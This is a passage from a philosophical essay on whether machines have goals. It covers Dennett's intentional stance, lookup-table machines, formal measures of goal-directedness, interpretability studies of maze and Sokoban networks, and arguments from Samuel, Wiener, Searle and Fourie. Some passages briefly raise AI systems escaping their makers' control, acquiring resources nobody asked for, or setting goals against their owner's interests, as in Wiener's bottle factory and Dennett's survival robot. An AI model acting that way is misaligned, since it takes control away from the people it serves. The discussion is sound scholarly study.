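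Critics still suspected that the beliefs and desires in Dennett's account were useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered with a definition, which he illustrated with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white. The least efficient way to transmit the picture is a bit map, which lists the color of every dot and takes 900 bits. A description such as "ten black followed by ten white" is much shorter. Each stray dot's position takes ten bits to give, so nine stray dots add only about 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the noise increases, and disappears when each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

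On this definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The last clause matters most for Nozick's objection, because it means a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. An observer's ignorance therefore does not create the pattern, and a cleverer observer does not make it disappear.

Dennett's main illustration was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and all follow one rule. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, will stay as it is if exactly two are on, and will otherwise be off. Some groups of cells persist, such as the glider, an arrangement of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. One can in principle build a general-purpose computer from gliders and similar parts, and it could run a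 chess program. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about 10 trillion cells.

An observer who knows the rule and the state of every cell knows all the physics of that world, and could work out the program's next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Looking for white's best move instead takes a moment and will probably give the right answer, though the program may play badly or debris may drift in and break it. McCarthy had used Life to argue that even inhabitants who knew the rule would need this shortcut. A robot made of Life cells can simulate its world only more slowly than the world runs, so it would have to ascribe purposes to other robots to cope with them.

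The definition allows the same data to contain more than one pattern. Dennett described two gamblers who bet on the next dot. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer, and both get rich. He accepted that two interpretations of a person may likewise predict about equally well, and that where they disagree there may be no further fact about what the person believes or wants.

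For the planning machine, however, there can be a fact about which description of its goal is correct. Suppose an observer has watched it travel only from (1,1) to (5,5). They could describe its goal as (5,5) or as the corner furthest from its start, and both descriptions would fit every trip. But the store contains the number of a square and nothing about distance from the start, so the machine would not head for the opposite corner if someone started it from (5,5).

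List keeps what is plausible in Dennett's view but, as his remarks on chess computers showed, he counts successful prediction only as evidence of agency, in the way that paw prints in the snow are evidence of a fox. This deals with the Martians, who can inspect people directly and so don't need the evidence that humans rely on. What they know makes no difference to whether anyone has a goal. It also allows the evidence to be misleading, as it was for Heider and Simmel's students. But List must then say what does make something an agent, and for this he relies on his definitions of belief and desire as kinds of representation.

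### A table with 21 billion rows

Dennett and List disagree most clearly about a machine that behaves exactly like a planner but does no planning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version. Programmers list every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. The machine finds one that begins with what the two parties have typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block argued that all the intelligence it showed would belong to the programmers.

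Nobody could build Block's machine, because the list would be impossibly long. An equivalent table for the five-by-five grid is practical. It would have one row for each combination of walls, position and goal, or about 21 billion rows. Each row would contain a direction or the instruction to stay put, which takes three bits, so the table would fit into about 7.9 gigabytes.

A machine that looks up its moves in this table behaves the same way as the planning machine, so nobody could tell the two apart by adding walls, pushing them off course or giving them new goals.

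By Dennett's criterion, the table machine has whatever beliefs and desires the planning machine has. The pattern in its behaviour is also real by his definition, because the description "takes a shortest route to its goal", with a rule for ties, can replace nearly all of the table, which is in effect a bit map of the planning machine's behaviour. Someone who sides with Block will say that how the moves are produced matters. The table machine never compares two routes. A search did that when somebody filled in the table, much as Kowalski's designer did the louse's thinking in advance.

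The table machine is a slightly awkward example because its goal setting still affects its moves. Fixing the goal permanently at (5,5) gives a simpler one. The table then needs only about 839 million rows, and no separate part of the machine represents (5,5). The machine still gets round any arrangement of walls that leaves a route open, so it strives in the weak sense as well as a planning machine with the same goal does. It does not strive in the middle sense, because no state in it stands for the end and selects the means.

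A defender of Dennett can reply that such tables work only in tiny worlds. The full table would have about 89 trillion rows for a six-by-six grid and about 10^34 for a ten-by-ten grid, the latter far more than anyone could store. A machine that coped with every arrangement of walls on the larger grid would almost certainly be working out its routes, so we could infer a good deal about its insides from its behaviour. Researchers have since built formal measures on the same idea, that a system probably has a goal if assuming the goal predicts its behaviour well.

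This is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence of a goal, and List could accept all of it, but it gives no reason to think that having a goal consists in behaving a certain way. On the small grid, the behaviour of both machines suggests a planner, but an engineer who opens them will find one only in the planning machine. Dennett can still say that both have the goal of reaching (5,5), but then he needs another word for what the planning machine has and the table machine lacks.

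## Tests for whether a machine has a goal

No behavioural test can distinguish the planning machine from the table machine, which makes the same moves without searching. Such tests may still be useful, because engineers often have to judge systems whose internal workings they cannot read. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have turned Dennett's intentional stance into formulas. Others have looked inside trained neural networks for a goal or a plan.

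### Agents and devices

Suppose a machine comes to five forks in a row and takes the branch towards a certain square each time. If it is an agent heading for that square, the probability of these five choices is 1. If it tosses a coin at each fork, the probability is 1/2 to the power of 5, or 1/32. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observations, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of an agent becomes

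1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33,

or about 0.97.

A coin-flipper is a weak rival to the agent hypothesis. Suppose the reflex machine would also have made all five choices. If the agent, the coin-flipper and the reflex machine start out equally likely, the probability of an agent is only 32/65, or about 0.49, and more forks of the same kind can never raise it above one half. But if the reflex machine would go up at a sixth fork and the machine being tested goes down towards the square, that choice rules out the reflex machine and raises the probability of an agent to 64/65.

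Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this kind of comparison for a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device followed a rule that directly linked what it detected to what it did. The rule could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 combinations and about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent took a shortest route to one of the balloons. Both could make mistakes at some rate. The researchers gave each class a probability of one half, divided among its members, and compared how well the two classes predicted the triangle's path.

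Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a class assigned to the path. Lower scores are better, and a gap of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
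| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because reaching the balloon by any route was hard. The triangle that switched goals partway counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to do so. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.1, worse than its device score.

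The random path shows a weakness of the method. A hypothesis of pure chance, with four equally likely moves at each step, would have scored 138.6 (100 times the natural logarithm of 4), which is better than either class. The probability of 0.92 for "device" therefore means only that devices fit the path less badly than agents do.

A system that does no planning can also be simpler to describe as an agent than as a device. AlphaGo contains a network that can play Go well by reacting to the position on the board, without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues accept that such a system invites the intentional stance. They agree with Dennett that the thermostat is a borderline case, because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

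They also found that the contrast between agents and devices fades if the class of devices includes every possible program. Some of those programs are planners, so anyone can describe an agent as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length. Evidence for an agent can then never outweigh that added length. To fix this, they penalise programs that take a long time to run. They call the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which descriptions the observer finds simple. It is therefore best treated as a measure of how useful it is to attribute a goal.

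### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a system is an agent by asking whether it would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock for an agent, since it blocks the pipe perfectly.

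Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that wants it should switch to going left, once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was and the ice begins to carry it the wrong way three times out of four.

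Experiments like this can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, and the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, then its position was only a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it still turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which can't adjust to a change in the effects of their actions once training has stopped.

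The planning machine gets a mixed result. It adapts at once to a new wall, which changes what the command "right" does on one square. But it gets stuck if someone swaps the wires for left and right. At (1,4) the search selects "right", the motor pushes the machine against the left-hand edge of the grid, and the camera shows that it hasn't moved. The search then keeps selecting "right", because it is programmed to treat that command as a move to the right. A program that learned the effects of its own commands would recover.

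Since the result depends on which effects change, the test seems better at measuring how widely a system adapts than at distinguishing agents from non-agents. It also doesn't show how a system chooses its moves, since the table machine would get the same mixed result.

### A score in bits

The adaptation test has another awkward feature, which is that the answer can depend on how the investigator labels things. Kenton and colleagues separate what happens on a single trial from the settings that govern all the trials, and they look for a system whose own setting responds to other settings. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that one could put the position of the cheese in either category, and that the method finds an agent only if it counts as a setting. They propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and call it maximum entropy goal-directedness,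 or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. U is a utility function, which describes a possible goal by giving every outcome a number. D is one of the system's choices, Pa_D is the information it has when it makes that choice, and |dom(D)| is the number of options.

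The model policies π′ are predictions of how a system with the goal U would behave. For each average level of U that some policy could reach, the model is the most random policy that reaches it. The models therefore cover every level of skill and require no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. The formula measures how well the best model predicts what the system does, then subtracts how well a guess that treats all options as equally likely predicts it. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and Σ_D sums over its choices.

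Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, its average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.72.

Guessing scores −1, so the mouse's goal-directedness is about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.28, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can make the score negative in such cases.

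The planning machine's first run on the original grid shows how the score adds up over several choices. The assumed goal is to stand on (5,5) after eight moves. The machine chooses among four commands at each move, so random guessing produces any particular run with probability 1 in 4^8, which corresponds to 16 bits. Five routes reach the goal, and the most random policy that always succeeds takes each of them a fifth of the time, which corresponds to about 2.3 bits. The planning machine scores the difference, about 13.7 bits. However, the reflex machine takes the same route on this grid and gets the same score.

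MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the situations that arise during the measurement. They suggest repeating the measurement after interventions like Kenton's. For example, adding two walls to the grid would stop the reflex machine from reaching the goal.

They tested the measure on a simulated cliff walk, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the walker towards the edge. As they made the walker's policy more random, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4, when it made random moves a tenth of the time, to almost zero (these scores use natural logarithms). When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, since many policies would get there anyway.

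A more serious limit of the measure is that every deterministic system gets the highest possible score if the investigator allows goals that concern the system's own actions, because one can always say that its goal was to do exactly what it did. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by making the investigator choose which features of the world the goal may concern. If the choice leaves out the system's actual goal, the score will be misleadingly low, so they treat the score as evidence about a goal and do not conclude from a low score that the system has none.

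### Looking inside

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a blog post about research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a system "mechanistically" goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. This is close to the middle sense of striving. The post points out that a maze-solver may use either good rules of thumb or a systematic search. A commenter replied that the two would behave alike only in the mazes that someone had tried. That is true of most rules of thumb, though not of a complete table, which is why changing the maze is such a good test.

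Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for statistical traces of goal pursuit. They generate policies in three ways:

- They choose the policy at random.
- They choose a random reward function and find a near-optimal policy for it.
- They do the same with a sparse reward function, which rewards only a few states, so that the policy should have to look further ahead.

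A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely a more demanding procedure is to produce it than a less demanding one. This ratio is estimated with a classifier, a program that learns to guess which procedure produced a policy. If both procedures are equally common and the classifier gives the more demanding one a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for classifying policies was whether they chose actions that left them in the same state. Policies that scored as goal-directed tended to avoid such actions. These classifiers used only features of the policies. To look inside a network, Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. They scored some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on one random token in each sequence, as a stand-in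 for sparse rewards. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes an input. When they tested the classifier on copies trained on different mathematics problems, it still distinguished those scored on one token, ten tokens and every token.

Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary, and this one doesn't seem to measure goals. All the copies learned to predict text about mathematics. The classifier may have detected how much feedback each copy received during training, which could leave traces in a network whether or not it pursues a goal.

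Studies of single networks provide better evidence, because the researchers changed what they found inside them and watched the effect. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner worked about equally well. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

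Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese forks from the route to the corner. Using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, they predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would gave 71.4 per cent. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the choice isn't simply random. The researchers concluded that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

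The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. They inspected these and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's route mainly, but not only, by indicating where the cheese is.

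Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by setting a single number, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that number. This resembles changing the planning machine's stored goal, though it works less reliably. It was hard to send the network to some places, especially those far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

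This is good evidence of an internal state that represents the goal and guides the behaviour. The network went towards the place the researchers had marked, as it should if the state represented somewhere to reach. This counts against the objection that they had only given the network a false perception, as if they had shown it a wall that wasn't there. The experiment doesn't show whether the network compares routes or follows local rules that happen to lead to the marked place.

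### Plans in a box-pushing network

Studies of networks that play Sokoban come closer to answering that. In this puzzle the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in search procedure or model of how the puzzle works.

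They required a planning system to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the activations at a single square and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have computed the answers itself. These probes did far better than probes given the puzzle instead of the activations.

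Together, the predictions for all the squares show what the network is about to do, with arrows that usually lead from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these arrows change as the network calculated. In one puzzle, it began with an obvious route that would not have worked and replaced it with a longer one. It extended several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The researchers then found that by altering the activations that encoded the plans, they could make the network carry out different ones.

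Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network plans. The network stores its future moves in certain channels. Small tables of weights, which encode how each move changes a position, extend a path from one square to the next. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace it. The planning machine's search also works outwards from the goal, but a programmer wrote it, whereas this network learned its search during training.

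These results make it hard to argue that only a hand-written program can strive in the middle sense. The Sokoban network selects its means using internal states that researchers have read and changed. Its goal is harder to locate than its plans. The targets on the board are part of the network's input, but its general tendency to put boxes on them may be spread over all the weights that build the plans, like the preferences of the simple learner on the grid.

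Changing a network's activations does not always change its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers moved either the agent or its goal on a grid and copied the resulting activations into the language model GPT-OSS-20B, one layer at a time. The model's chosen action did not change in any of 456 runs. The information may be spread over several layers, in which case changing one layer would not be enough.

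### Whether anything objective is left to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither kind of test measures goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But whether a model fits can be objective, as Chalmers argued about computation. Anyone who applies MacDermott's formula to the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, with the same options and the same possible goal, will get 0.28 bits. The critique is more troubling if investigators have so much freedom in choosing the options and goals that they learn little about the mouse from the result.

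In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole then behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard think MacDermott's measure can handle this case, depending on how the problem is set up. It can if the goal concerns only whether the mouse reaches the black hole, because every policy then does equally well, the only model policy is the random one, and the score is zero. But they argue that zero is also the highest possible score here, so the measure has not shown that the mouse lacks the goal.

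That is correct, but it shows only that a behavioural test can't detect a goal that makes no difference to behaviour. An experimenter can remedy this by weakening the black hole until the mouse has to walk to it. When no such change is possible, looking inside the machine may help. For example, if someone walls off the planning machine's goal square, the machine stays still and scores zero for that goal, but an engineer can still read the square's number in its store.

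Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it feeling hungry. Each added condition gives a new goal, and one could keep adding conditions forever.

Experiments can settle many of these questions. If the mouse walks past the cheese to get to an olive, it didn't want only cheese. But no series of experiments could exclude every alternative, and for some systems there may be no fact about which of two similar goals they have. This ambiguity affects the scores, as the cliff walk shows. When the goal was three squares wide, the best policy headed for the nearest square and scored 16.8 for the intended goal. When the researchers used a program to find the best-fitting goal, the score was about twice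 as high.

This objection rules out saying how goal-directed a system is without stating which goals are being considered, but it doesn't rule out saying that one stated goal predicts the system's behaviour better than another. The objection is also weaker when the investigator can look inside the system, since the planning machine's store contains no condition about arriving within an hour. The maze network is harder to interpret, but editing its channels is a better way to find out what it is heading for than adding conditions to a description of its behaviour.

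Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system helps, because systems can pursue the same goal by very different mechanisms. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that a universal goal detector can be built, but it is weak evidence against the maze and Sokoban studies. A network that sorts points has a task, but it doesn't correct for disturbances or choose between ways of doing it, so there may have been no goal to find. The classifiers also had to find a pattern common to many separately trained networks. Mini and colleagues instead examined the activations of one network while it worked, and changed them.

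Rajcic and Søgaard cite experiments suggesting that real mice encode their progress through a task and need not represent the goal explicitly. If so, a search for a stored goal could find nothing in an animal that plainly has a goal. Failing to find a representation is therefore poor evidence that a system has no goal, and it counts against striving in the middle sense only if the search was thorough.

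Their last problem arises when there is more than one agent. Two mice look for the same cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's choice, so the causal diagram that MacDermott's method requires contains a loop. Game theory can handle such loops, but it needs extra assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of choices.

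This is a serious practical limit, since many machines act among people and other machines. But it is no reason to think that the mice have no goals, just as a chess position can have a best move that is too hard to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard say that they don't consider such measures fundamentally misguided, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. An experimenter can sometimes make the assumptions fit by replacing one of the two mice with a puppet that follows a known rule. The other mouse then faces an ordinary environment, and the tests for a single agent apply to it.

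## Whether the goal belongs to the machine or to its maker

Someone can accept that the number in the planning machine's store guides its route and still deny that the machine has a goal of its own, because a programmer chose the number. On this view, the machine has only a derived goal, as a mousetrap does, and only the programmer wants the counter in the corner.

### Wiener and Samuel

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made this objection forcefully in 1960, in a reply in *Science* to an article by Norbert Wiener, who had helped write the 1943 paper on purpose and feedback. Wiener's main example was a kind of program that Samuel had pioneered, which learned to play draughts (checkers).

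Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The simplest game-playing machine scores each move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and makes the move with the highest score. A learning machine also periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights fit the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat their programmers at draughts. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them.

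Samuel's reply appeared that September. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that the intentions it seems to have "are the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified.

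Wiener and Samuel were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's purpose comes from, while Wiener was worried about control. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. But Wiener too wrote of "the purpose put into the machine", and he advised making sure that it is the purpose we really want. Both men can be right, because a machine can have a goal that somebody gave it and reach it by means that nobody foresaw.

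When the new walls appear, the planning machine has to step down from (3,4) to (3,3), which is one of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". The programmer never thought of that square and may not know that the walls are there, so it is odd to call the step the programmer's intention. Samuel was right that the step derives from the goal and the search, but the machine derives it from a map that the programmer has not seen.

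Wiener compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience "do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. The comparison also counts against Samuel's view, since a slave on an errand is himself pursuing a goal, even though someone else chose it. Samuel could reply that the slave had a will before anyone gave him orders.

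Samuel said that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's". He omits the position that people have wills even though their actions have mechanical causes. List's account of free will is one version of this position.

Samuel (1981) still held the same view two decades later, when he commented on a 1952 paper by Wiener. Wiener had himself denied in that paper that machines threaten people through "an independent will and purpose". Samuel noted that computers had become more complex since 1952, but thought Wiener's conclusion still held.

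The computer scientist Robin Hill takes a similar view in Communications of the ACM. She denies that AlphaGo wants to win, and holds that any apparent will in a machine shows the effects of an earlier will. She then considers where a want could be in a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which has a set of states, a table of rules and a tape of symbols. A programmer could write a goal into any of these, but each time Hill asks what put it there. She would not accept a random change to a symbol as an answer, because she takes wanting to be deliberate.

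People would fail this test too. A thirsty walker did not decide to be thirsty. If her want is hers only when an earlier act of will produced it, we have to ask what produced that act, and so on without end. So either some wants belong to creatures that did nothing to produce them, or no wants belong to anyone.

### Searle's three kinds of intentionality

Searle's objection concerns intentionality, the way a thought, a wish or a sentence is about something, so it applies no matter who chose the goal. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguished three cases. Someone who has drunk nothing all day and says "I am thirsty" is reporting intrinsic intentionality, a real desire for water. If they say their lawn is thirsty, they are describing figuratively how dry ground absorbs water, and the lawn has only "as-if" intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means that the speaker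 is very thirsty, but its intentionality is derived, since the words mean nothing apart from the people who use them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle grounds the derived intentionality of language in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind, which he considers more basic and biological.

These cases roughly match possessed, attributed and derived goals. The main difference is that Searle counts a state as intrinsically intentional only if it is conscious or could become so, whereas the definition of a possessed goal leaves that open.

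Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...". He called tools "extensions of our purposes", and thought this was why people find it natural to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature.

Searle supported this with the Chinese room thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back. He does not know that the characters he receives are questions about a story, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, but he understands none of the Chinese.

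Some critics replied that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle's answer is the part of his argument most relevant to goals. He imagines that, unknown to the man in the room, some of the characters he receives come from the robot's camera and some of those he passes out move its arms and legs. The robot may walk about and hammer in nails, but the man "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm". Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

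If Chalmers is right that the man and the program he carries out are two systems, the robot's goals need not be the man's. Searle replies to such arguments that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be just a part of him, so if he does not understand Chinese, neither does the system. But a part can do things that the whole does not, as when a white blood cell chases a bacterium through a man's body while he is trying to do something else.

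Searle would probably say that the white blood cell chases things only in the sense that the lawn is thirsty. This is harder to say of the planning machine, because changing its stored number sends it to another square. The lawn has no part that stands for water and could be changed to make it thirsty for something else. The machine would also keep heading for its square if everyone who had programmed or used it were dead, so its goal is not solely in their minds.

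Searle also points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a search program connected to a motor moves a real counter to a real square. If he is right, the machine does not understand what it is doing. That is a serious problem for striving in the strong sense, but striving in the middle sense does not require understanding.

Searle's argument also supports Samuel less than it may seem to. Searle thought it obvious that an artificial machine could think if its makers duplicated the relevant causes in the brain. His objection to computers was that they work only by manipulating symbols, not that people made them.

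### The bed and the oak

For Fourie (2025), it does matter that people made the machine. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* draws on Aristotle's view that a natural thing contains a source of its characteristic changes. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because of what it is. A wooden bed has no such source by virtue of being a bed. It can burn, but only because it is wood, and if it stops being a bed, someone has to rebuild it. Its purpose, to be slept on, comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie argues that AI systems are complex artefacts, and that ends such as maximising a reward or serving users are external to them "in precisely the way that the bed's function is extrinsic".

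Fourie's systems have layers, as the planning machine does. Hardware is the material for computing infrastructure, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a service. People can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict. Each end makes some means necessary, just as a house requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. It explains how a system might start to acquire resources, for instance, although nobody told it to. The planning machine's step down to (3,3) is a small example, because the walls leave no other short route to its goal.

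The bed is a poor model for such a machine. Like a stag's antlers, it has a function but no goal. It also stays broken if someone removes a slat, whereas the planning machine finds another route if someone blocks the first. That change comes from the goal and search inside the machine, and Aristotle looked for roughly this kind of inner source of change in natural things. Fourie accepts that AI systems can have feedback loops and even modify themselves, but adds that they do so within limits that people have imposed. This explains where the systems' goals come from, but it doesn't show that a goal remains external to a machine after someone has built it in.

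Aristotle would still have had good reason to distinguish the machine from the oak, because the machine does not grow, repair itself or produce other machines. Some philosophers think that nothing could matter to it without a need to do these things.

### Dennett's sleeper

Dennett answered the argument from makers with a story in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until then. You can't rely on anyone to look after it. You could install the capsule in a sheltered place with a good supply of energy, but you would die if conditions there changed. Or you could put it inside a giant robot that can move around, watch for danger and find new sources of energy.

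This robot would have to keep you alive for centuries in situations you cannot foresee. It might meet robots protecting other sleepers, and have to compete or cooperate with them. A list of moves would be useless, so you would have to enable it to assess its situation and set itself new goals. You could not be sure that these would always serve your interests. Still, all its goals would come from your wish to survive, so on Samuel's view they would be yours, or derived from yours.

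Dennett then applied the same reasoning to people. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, bodies are survival machines for genes. We want food and shelter because such wants helped our ancestors' genes persist. By this reasoning, our goals are derived just as the robot's are, so if ours are still real, the robot's origin is no reason to deny that it has goals.

A critic can reply that we could not have borrowed our goals from anyone, because genes have no desires and natural selection shaped our ancestors without any purpose. The robot's case is different because the sleeper wanted to survive and built it for that purpose.

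A maker's intention does not seem to prevent a creature from having a goal of its own. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, while nobody bred wolves to stalk deer. But the two animals have such similar brains that it is hard to believe the wolf has its own goal while the collie only carries out its breeder's. The collie itself wants to herd, and the breeder's intention helps to explain why.

Searle could accept all this and say that the collie has a brain with the right causal powers, while Dennett's robot has only a program. This reply is consistent, but it no longer relies on the goal having come from a maker. Samuel might instead object that breeders only choose among dogs, whereas a programmer specifies exactly what the goal will be. But a parent can tell a child exactly which newspaper to fetch, and a willing child then has the goal of fetching it. So it seems a goal can belong to the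 system that pursues it even if someone else intended it beforehand or specified it precisely.

### Selection and learning

Some philosophers think history also matters because it determines what a goal is directed at. Ruth Millikan developed such a theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is why hearts still exist. Similarly, what an inner state represents depends on how such states helped the ancestors of the creature that uses them, so neither functions nor representations require anyone to have intended them.

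A theory like this can explain mistakes. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, even if it cannot pump. Similarly, the behaviour of the thermostat that reads two degrees too low suggested a goal of 22 degrees, but its design history suggests that the goal is 20 and the extra two degrees are an error.

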